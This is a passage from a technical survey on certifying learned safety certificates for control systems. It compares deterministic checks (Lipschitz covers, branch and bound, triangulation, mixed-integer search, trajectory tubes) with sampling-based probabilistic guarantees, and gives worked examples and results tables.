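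The program also reports success when its upper and lower limits on the minimum are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even though the condition may still fail by up to 10⁻⁶. For the quadrotor and the arm, the required rate of decrease is only 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the equilibrium, so a run that stopped this way would not prove a strict decrease at distances below 1. The certified regions can also be small. In a network of eight coupled variables, the certified region filled 0.85 percent of the box, though the largest ball that fits inside an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6 percent of it.

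### Building the function from triangles

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* describes a method that chooses the function and the proof together, whereas branch and bound checks a function that is already fixed. The sampled states become the corners of simplices, which are triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. V is linear on each simplex, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere. Such a function is also a ReLU network, but an optimiser adjusts the corner values directly instead of the weights.

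With the sign converted, the condition at every corner x_j of simplex i is

V(x_j⁺) > g_i·V(x_j) + b·L·c_i,

where x_j⁺ is a recorded next state, b is the steepest slope of V anywhere, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in state and action together, and c_i is the largest distance between corners, counting their actions as well. The optimiser may choose any g_i ≥ 0. Where V is positive, g_i = 0 gives the ordinary invariance condition. Where V is negative, a large g_i makes the right-hand side very low, so states outside the claimed safe set impose almost no restriction.

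Any state x inside the simplex is a weighted average of the corners, and the condition extends to x by applying the same weighted average of the corners' actions. The next state is then within L·c_i of each corner's next state, so V at the next state is at least the weighted average of the corners' next values minus b·L·c_i. Unlike a ball proof of the barrier property, this proof needs no allowance for the term g_i·V(x), because V is linear on the simplex and V(x) is therefore exactly the weighted average of the corner values.

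The slope b is a global constant, so the saving comes from the size of the simplices. In the one-dimensional example with V = 0.8 − |x|, the interval at each end of S can be at most about 0.02 long, and each interval further in can be twice as long as the one before it. This takes about 12 corners, compared with 39 evenly spaced samples for the same closed-loop constant. Well-placed balls needed only three samples, even with a looser constant, because the error in a ball depends on the distance from its centre, while the error in a simplex depends on its full width. The saving for a given V therefore doesn't come from using linear pieces.

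The condition multiplies V by the factors g_i, so the optimiser can't solve for both in a single convex problem. Instead, it solves a series of convex problems, each of which makes a small change to both and replaces their product with a safe upper bound. Once it has a valid set, each later step keeps the set valid while trying to enlarge it. Like the ball check, the method can find only sets whose boundary states all move strictly inwards.

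All the tests had two state variables. A linear system took 441 samples on a grid, and a nonlinear one took 10,201. When the program instead started with a coarse grid for the linear system and added samples where they were needed, it ended with 453. That is slightly more than the regular grid, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the reduction in samples that the theory allows. In higher dimensions, the number of conditions also grows. The standard way of cutting a six-dimensional cube into simplices produces 720, each with its own conditions, and the paper notes that common triangulation methods become difficult beyond six dimensions.

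### Solving for a counterexample

A verifier can also work with the weights directly and take no samples at all. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, turn the invariance condition into a search for a state x with

V(x) ≥ 0 and V(F(x)) ≤ 0.

If a solver proves that no such state exists, the set where V ≥ 0 is invariant. A similar search for states with V(x) ≥ 0 and l(x) ≤ 0 determines whether the constraint condition holds.

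The search becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input a between −p and q. Its output z then satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ a + p(1 − δ), z ≤ qδ, with δ equal to 0 or 1.

Setting δ = 1 forces z = a, and δ = 0 forces z = 0, so these inequalities describe the unit exactly. The solver branches on the switches δ and discards combinations that contradict the linear constraints. A MaxMin pair needs one switch, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). This kind of check therefore also works for networks that preserve gradient norms.

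Because the description is exact, the proof needs no slack to cover the states between samples. In the one-dimensional example, the claimed set |x| ≤ 0.99 took 1,189 evenly spaced samples, but the solver needs only one search because no state satisfies both inequalities. For |x| ≤ 1, the edge state x = 1 maps to itself, so both values are 0 and the solver returns it as a counterexample, although the set is safe. The proof therefore still needs some slack, but only enough to exceed the solver's numerical tolerance.

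Yang and colleagues tested on nine control tasks, which they published as the Cersyve-9 benchmark. They start from a critic trained with the standard discount at γ = 0.9, whose positive set is usually too large, and retrain it on counterexamples until the solver finds no more. The last column gives the share of safe states that the certified set contains. A sampled state counts as safe if the fixed policy, starting there, avoids failure for 100 steps.

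| Task | State variables | Dynamics | Final check | Safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | nonlinear | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | nonlinear | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | nonlinear | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cartpole | 4 | nonlinear | 172 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | nonlinear | 48 s | 59% |
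| Robot dog | 5 | nonlinear | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | linear | 5.5 s | 40% |

Checking time is only weakly related to the number of state variables. The arm has the most variables, but its checking time is among the shortest because its dynamics are linear and add no switches. For the nonlinear tasks, a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each represents the dynamics. V is the same size and appears twice in the search, so there are up to 192 switches, which allow about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. Most of these never arise, and Yang and colleagues found that checking time was roughly proportional to the number of linear pieces the networks actually have.

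They therefore train the networks to have fewer pieces by adding a penalty when neighbouring states activate different units. On the quadrotor, this cut the checking time from more than two hours to 2.9 seconds. But a stronger penalty also makes the dynamics network less accurate, and the certificate doesn't reflect that loss.

Retraining can also shrink the certified set, because a network can remove counterexamples most easily by including fewer states. On the robot arm, the set shrank to nothing. Yang and colleagues counter this by looking for states just outside the set that are not failures and whose next state lies inside it. Adding such a state to an invariant set keeps the set invariant, so they include a term in the training loss that rewards the network for adding it. With this term, the arm's certified set contained 40 percent of the safe states, and the cartpole's share rose from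 1 to 40 percent.

### Finding the failures sooner

Each failed solver run yields only one counterexample, so Yang and colleagues first search for violations by following gradients from many random states. This search can miss a distant group of violations, which starts the slow solver too early. The robot arm required 15 solver runs.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) maps the violations over the whole state space instead. The method labels random states by whether they violate either condition, trains an ensemble of decision trees on the labels, and uses the trees to divide the space into boxes. The boxes marked as violating are meant to cover a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95 percent, with high confidence. The method then draws new training states from these boxes and checks each one before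 using it.

The random samples do not weaken the final certificate, because the mixed-integer solver still has to prove both conditions. On four of the nine tasks and a small racing car, this training took less time than the gradient-based search and generally produced larger certified regions. Clement and colleagues also used the racing car's certificate in a safety filter with a linear backup controller. The car completed its trials on a real circuit without violating a safety constraint.

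When the real dynamics are nonlinear, both groups prove safety only for a fitted ReLU model. Clement and colleagues' guarantee for the filter assumes that the model matches the closed-loop system exactly throughout the certified set, which a fitted network rarely does. The races are evidence that the mismatch was harmless on that circuit, but they don't prove that the real system is safe.

A Lipschitz cap on V offers a way to close this gap. If the model's predicted next state is never more than e from the real one, V at the real next state is at least the predicted value minus L_V·e. The solver can then search for a state with

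V(x) ≥ 0 and V(F̂(x)) ≤ L_V·e,

where F̂ is the fitted model. If none exists, the set is invariant for the real system. The engineer has to prove the error limit e over the whole set, which for a known formula is a smaller branch-and-bound problem that doesn't involve V. For a black-box simulator, proving it takes a cover again.

### Following one trajectory

After training, the proof behind Li and colleagues' certificates uses only the learned policy, which doesn't have to be optimal, and bounds on the dynamics and the margins. The certificates don't require a bound on the value network or an invariant set, even though the paper's title includes "Lipschitz continuous value function."

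As described earlier, the program simulates the policy without disturbances and limits how far the real system can drift from that simulation when it receives the same actions. Write Δ_t for this limit at step t, so that Δ_0 is ρ, the radius of the ball of starting states. In one step the dynamics stretch the existing distance by at most a factor of L_f, and a disturbance of size at most D adds at most L_fd·D. Hence

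Δ_{t+1} = L_f·Δ_t + L_fd·D,

and applying this repeatedly gives

Δ_t = L_f^t·ρ + (1 + L_f + … + L_f^(t−1))·L_fd·D.

At each step t, the real trajectory stays within Δ_t of the simulated one. This bound does not depend on the policy's Lipschitz constant, because both trajectories use the same recorded actions. If the target margin r exceeds L_r·Δ_t at some step t, and the constraint margin c exceeds L_c·Δ_τ at every step τ up to t, then every trajectory from the starting ball reaches the target safely.

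This proof covers the recorded actions, not the policy as a feedback controller. A policy that reacts to a gust will choose other actions, so a robot that relies on the proof has to replay the recorded sequence. Errors also accumulate without feedback. With L_f = 1.2, the starting error grows 237-fold in 30 steps, so the check is useful only for very short tasks.

### Replacing the ball with a tighter set

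A ball widens equally in all directions, even those that a disturbance cannot affect. In the drone race, only the rival's acceleration is uncertain, but the ball also widens in the controlled drone's position. If each step lasts 0.1 s, so that L_f is about 1.051, and ρ = 0.1, then after 15 steps the starting error contributes 0.21 to the radius and the rival's disturbance another 0.22. The target requires the controlled drone to be less than 0.3 m from the centre of the gate on each sideways axis. Because the total radius is 0.43, the check fails at that step even if the simulated drone is exactly in the centre. But the drone's position along one axis can be off by at most 0.18 m, since a starting error of 0.1 shared between position and velocity can't shift it further in 1.5 s.

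The second certificate of Li and colleagues tracks such directions. It describes all possible trajectories by linear upper and lower bounds on each step of the dynamics, together with the limits on the starting error and the disturbance. For every step, it then finds the lowest value each margin can take over these trajectories. Each minimization is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that allows limits on vector lengths as well as linear constraints, and solvers handle it reliably.

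The target must have flat sides, or the designer has to replace it with a smaller target that does. The constraints may be quadratic, so the method can express the rule that one drone must stay outside a disc around the other. The race has six target conditions and five constraints, and one more problem bounds the height difference between the drones, so a horizon of 15 steps requires solving at most 192 small problems. The drones' dynamics are linear, so the step bounds can be exact. In the highway task, the car's steering is nonlinear, so the bounds have to come from a Taylor expansion or a Lipschitz constant.

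Li and colleagues compared their policy with three standard methods that maximise a reward under constraints. The table gives the share of random starting states from which each policy reached the target safely under random disturbances.

| Policy | Drone race, learned set | Drone race, cone-certified set | Highway, learned set | Highway, cone-certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 88.9% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
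| Soft actor-critic with constraints | 80.1% | 99.5% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| Deterministic policy gradient with constraints | 62.8% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | did not converge | did not converge | 95.7% | 94.5% |

The other policies sometimes failed from certified states because they didn't always choose the safe actions that the certificate lists. Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starting states. The controlled drone overtook its rival from all 50, once they excluded a few crashes caused by low batteries or failures of the motion-tracking cameras, which the certificate doesn't cover.

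### Cheap checks, expensive covers

The computation for one ball grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and the horizon, so both certificates are practical during operation, at the 10 Hz reported earlier, when a robot needs to check the safety of only the states near its current one.

Certifying a region in advance means checking each ball in a cover separately, and the number of balls still grows exponentially with the dimension. Covering a box of side 2 in 12 dimensions with a grid of balls of radius 0.1 requires 3.4 × 10¹⁸ balls, which would take about 11 billion years to check at ten per second. Li and colleagues use 10,000 random states to estimate the size of the certified set without covering it.

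### Choosing a check

The best choice depends mainly on what the engineer knows about the dynamics. If the dynamics are piecewise linear, or the engineer has a fitted model with a proven error bound, the mixed-integer check is the natural first choice because it is the least conservative. Branch and bound with derivatives suits smooth dynamics with a known formula. If the engineer has only a black-box simulator, only methods based on Lipschitz constants apply, and a strict proof requires constants that don't come from samples.

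| Check | What it needs | What it proves | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover of balls | Lipschitz constants of V and the closed loop | Invariance of a whole set | 2 variables, with an estimated constant |
| Branch and bound, Wei and colleagues | A formula for the dynamics and a smooth function | Decrease of a Lyapunov function over a region | 8 variables, 9.5 h |
| Triangulation, *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* | Recorded steps and a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics | Invariance of a whole set | 2 variables |
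| Mixed-integer search, Yang and colleagues | All weights and piecewise linear dynamics | Invariance of a whole set, for the fitted model | 6 variables, 5.5 s |
| Trajectory tube, Li and colleagues | Bounds on the dynamics and the disturbance | Safe arrival at a target from one ball | 12 variables, about 0.1 s per ball |

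## When is a probabilistic guarantee from random samples the better choice?

The deterministic checks of whole regions have handled at most eight state variables, far fewer than many robots have. An engineer who can accept that a small share of the claimed safe set may be unsafe can instead simulate the system from random states and count the failures. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

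### Raising the level until no run fails

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, start with a trained value network V and the policy π that goes with it. Their networks come from DeepReach, a program that fits V to the continuous-time reachability equation over a fixed horizon T, but the method works for any network and policy:

1. Draw N states at random from those where V exceeds the current level δ. In the first round δ is −∞, so the states come from the whole state space.
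2. Simulate π from each state until time T and record the lowest margin l along the way.
3. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest V among the starting states of the failed runs, and return to step 1 with fresh states.
4. If no run fails, stop and claim the states with V > δ as safe.

In the earlier example, the system x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u fails when |x| exceeds 2, and its largest safe set is |x| ≤ 1. Suppose a network has learned the slightly optimistic V = 1.05 − |x|, and the policy is −x, cut off at ±1. If we simulate 200 steps from each of 13,809 random states between −2 and 2, about half of the runs fail. The failed start with the highest V lies just outside |x| = 1, so δ rises to about 0.0499, which leaves the claimed set barely larger than the largest safe set. A few more rounds usually remove the last failures.

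Lin and Bansal drew 75,683 states per round and typically needed three or four rounds. For a car with three state variables that must avoid a disc, a deliberately undertrained network needed δ = 0.37 and a fully trained one needed δ = −0.0016. The negative correction enlarged the claimed set. For three cars avoiding each other, with nine state variables, the correction removed 26 percent of the learned safe set. They still found between 3 and 32 failures among a million new states from each corrected set.

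A single level is wasteful if the errors are concentrated in one place. The undertrained network was wrong mainly for cars heading in one direction. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict the outcome of each run, sorted the states into ten groups by its output and corrected each group separately. This enlarged the certified safe set by 35 percent.

### How many runs does it take?

Suppose more than a share ε of the claimed set S leads to failure. A run from a random state in S then succeeds with a probability below 1 − ε, so N independent runs all succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. If this number is at most β, an engineer who sees N successes can conclude with confidence 1 − β that at most a share ε of S is unsafe. The required number of runs is

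N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶ this gives 13,809 runs, whether the system has two state variables or 200. Increasing the confidence by lowering β to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of runs, but dividing ε by ten takes ten times as many.

The 2022 paper uses a looser formula, which gives 75,683 states for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, but 36,823 are enough for those values. A bad set can pass by luck in any round, so with up to M rounds the confidence is only 1 − Mβ, though this makes no practical difference at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

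If the method tolerates no failures at all, a handful of bad states can determine the level. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some. If k of N runs from a fixed set S fail, at most a share ε of S is unsafe with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N,i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true share were exactly ε. The table uses ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶.

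| Failed runs | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,809 | 0 |
| 1 | 16,681 | 0.006% |
| 10 | about 34,400 | 0.029% |
| 100 | about 156,000 | 0.064% |

For the three cars, lowering the guarantee from 99.999 to 99.974 percent raised the certified share of the state space from 56 to 81 percent.

The formula applies to a single set chosen before sampling. An engineer who tries many levels on the same runs and keeps the largest set that passes is more likely to keep one that passed by luck. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) corrects for this by dividing β by the number of candidate levels. With 100 levels, the required number of failure-free runs rises only from 13,809 to 18,412.

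### The link to conformal prediction

Many papers derive such guarantees from conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's output into a range that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It gives each of N calibration examples a score, sorts the scores and uses one of the highest as a cut-off. Here the score is the negative of the lowest margin along a run, so failures have the highest scores.

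Lin and Bansal derived their formula from scenario optimization, which replaces a condition on all possible cases with the same condition on random samples. Here the task is to find the smallest number that is at least as large as every score except the k highest. That number is also the conformal cut-off, and Lin and Bansal prove that both methods give the same binomial sum.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) identifies a mistake in this use of conformal prediction. The method requires an error rate fixed in advance, but Lin and Bansal set it from the number of failures they observed. Correcting this within conformal prediction requires dividing β by N + 1. The original formula is still valid, because it is also the standard bound for a holdout test, which counts a finished model's errors on fresh data.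 On reachable sets of an oscillator, with 1,500 samples, the average bound on the error was 2.3 percent with the holdout test and 2.8 percent with the corrected conformal method.

Conformal guarantees are also often weaker than they look. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes average coverage over many calibration sets from a guarantee for the one set an engineer has. If the cut-off is the highest of 999 scores, a new score stays below it with a probability of 99.9 percent on average, but the probability is lower for about 37 percent of calibration sets. With 13,809 scores, it is below 99.9 percent for one calibration set in a million.

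### How much can be certified?

The table lists the certified share of the state space in two papers, both with β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | State variables | Unsafe share allowed | Original network | Improved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 3 | 0.1% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Race car | 7 | 0.1% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.1% | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 0.1% | 38.2% | 97.1% |
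| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.01% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0.01% | 0% | 19% |
| Three cars | 9 | 0.01% | 78.2% | 80.0% |

The first four rows come from *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), in which Feng, Qiu and Bansal added trajectories from a planning program to DeepReach's training data. The last three come from Lin and Bansal, who retrained V to predict the lowest margin along runs of its own policy. None of the shares could reach 100 percent, because part of each state space is truly unsafe. For example, the drone's true safe set fills only 26.2 percent of its state space.

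The zeros show a limit of level correction, which can move the cut-off but can't reorder the states. If some doomed states have values near the top, the cut-off has to go above them, and almost no states remain. The quality of the network matters more here than the number of state variables. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the race car needed planned trajectories from 300,000 starting states, ten times as many as the quadrotor.

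*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies the same correction to learned barrier functions. Subtracting δ from V leaves its gradient unchanged, which is convenient for controllers that use the gradient to choose their actions.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is about the share of S from which the policy fails, measured under the distribution the engineer sampled from. It doesn't give a probability of failure for a particular state, since the policy either fails from that state or doesn't.

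In high dimensions, a region can be wide yet fill only a small share of the volume. The largest ball inside a 12-dimensional cube fills only 0.033 percent of it, so a cube that is 99.9 percent safe can contain an unsafe ball that touches every face. A sample of 13,809 random states would miss this ball completely about one time in 90. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the related point that conformal estimates of reachable sets need not be close to the full set in Hausdorff distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two sets.

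The runs also end at the horizon. In the one-dimensional example, no 30-step run starting in |x| ≤ 1.05 fails, because even a start at 1.05 takes 32 steps to fail. The bound then correctly certifies the set for 30 steps, although the system eventually fails from almost 5 percent of it. The race car's horizon is 1 s, and the car needs at least 0.84 s to stop from top speed. An engineer can't combine several such guarantees to cover a longer time, because after the first run the system may have left S, and its state no longer follows the sampling distribution.

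Lin and Bansal simulate without disturbances. Adding random gusts would cover gusts of that kind, but not an adversary. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray cover the worst case for a wheeled robot with a Lipschitz argument. If disturbances can change the robot's velocity by up to d̄ and its turning rate by up to d̄_θ, its position after time t is off by at most

r(t) = d̄·t + ½·v_max·d̄_θ·t²,

where v_max is its top speed. As in Li and colleagues' trajectory tubes, a run counts as a success only if its margins are large enough to absorb this error, and the robot has to replay the recorded actions. With d̄ = 0.1 m/s, d̄_θ = 0.1 rad/s and a top speed of 1 m/s, the required margin after 2 s is 0.4 m.

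A controller may visit the unsafe part of S much more often than random sampling does. For example, a robot with a safety filter can spend much of its time at the edge of S, where a wrong sign is most likely. If all the unsafe states lie in a shell that fills 1 percent of S, a guarantee with ε = 0.001 allows a tenth of that shell to be unsafe. Drawing another 13,809 states from the shell alone would be a sensible precaution.

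Givens, Johnson and colleagues (*ConDR*, 2026) show how far the two rates can differ. They train V with a loss that penalizes overestimates of safety more heavily than underestimates. In a two-aircraft pursuit game with six state variables, their network classified only 0.06 percent of the unsafe states as safe. But when they used it as a filter against a learned adversary, the aircraft collided from 7.8 percent of the starting states that were truly safe. Wrong actions may explain many of these collisions, because the filter takes its actions from the gradient of V, which can be wrong even where the sign of V is right.

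Givens and colleagues measure how far V is from satisfying the reachability equation at 200,000 random points. This gives an error bound that holds on 99 percent of the sampling distribution, with 99.9 percent confidence. If the bound held everywhere, shifting V accordingly would give a deterministic certificate even against the worst adversary, but they acknowledge that finitely many samples can't establish that it does.

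Correcting the level can change which states the robot visits. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrated five critics on a highway task with ten state variables. At a target error rate of 6 percent, the vehicle crashed or left the road in 22 percent of 50 test runs with the critic that had the largest correction (2.37), compared with 2 percent for the critic with the smallest (0.87). They suggest the larger correction made the filter intervene in states its safe policy had rarely met in training.

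Their calibration has another weakness, because it compares the critic with each run's discounted value. That value can be positive even if the run ends in failure, as it was for the vehicle without working controls.

Tabbara and colleagues therefore recommend a second test of the complete system, including the filter, from random starts and with the true margins. If the starts are representative, this test measures how often the deployed system fails, but it needs many runs. Using all five critics together gave two failures in 50 runs, which shows only that the failure rate is below about 12 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The same calculation applies to hardware tests. The 50 successful drone flights of Li and colleagues would, on their own, show only that the failure rate is below 5.8 percent.

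### Random runs or a Lipschitz proof?

A probabilistic guarantee from random samples requires only a simulator and independent draws. The simulator can be a black box with jumps, and the network can contain attention layers or anything else without a known Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz proof requires valid constants for V, the policy and the dynamics, but it covers every state in S, for unlimited time and under every disturbance within the assumed bound.

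For small systems, the proof can even take less computation. The earlier cover for two state variables had 841 samples, far fewer than 13,809, and the one for four variables took milliseconds to check. Up to about six variables, an engineer with trustworthy constants and enough slack has little reason to accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. With a dozen or more coupled variables, random runs are often the only way to learn anything about the whole set.

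Testing with random runs requires no slack, so it can also retain safe states that lie in the uncertifiable band. In the one-dimensional example, no cover can prove that the largest safe set, |x| ≤ 1, is invariant, but under the policy −x every state in that set stays where it is, so every run succeeds. Nobody appears to have measured how much safe volume the two methods recover on the same high-dimensional system.

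### Combining them

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray's method partly combines proof and statistics, since each run is a proof that holds for all disturbances and the statistics cover only the choice of starting state. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) instead learns a model of unknown dynamics and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to bound the model's error. It then uses reachability analysis to check whether the system is likely to stay safe for a fixed number of steps.

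An engineer could also prove the most critical states safe and test the rest with random runs. The proved region has to be an invariant set itself, such as the states where V is at least some level c. The engineer can then draw random states from the band outside it and count a run as a success only if it enters the proved set without failing. The starting state of a successful run is safe forever, so the horizon no longer limits the guarantee.

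In the one-dimensional example, 1,189 evenly spaced samples are enough to prove that the set |x| ≤ 0.99 is invariant. Under full control, almost every state in the band 0.99 < |x| < 1 enters this set within 150 steps. If 13,809 runs from random states in the band all succeed, then at most 0.1 percent of the band is unsafe, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. Because the band is 1 percent of the full interval and the rest is proved safe, at most 0.001 percent of the interval is unsafe.

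Nobody appears to have tested this division on a learned safety critic. It requires a policy that moves the system inwards from the band, and a safe policy may not do this. For example, under the policy −x, a system that starts in the band never fails but also never reaches the proved set.
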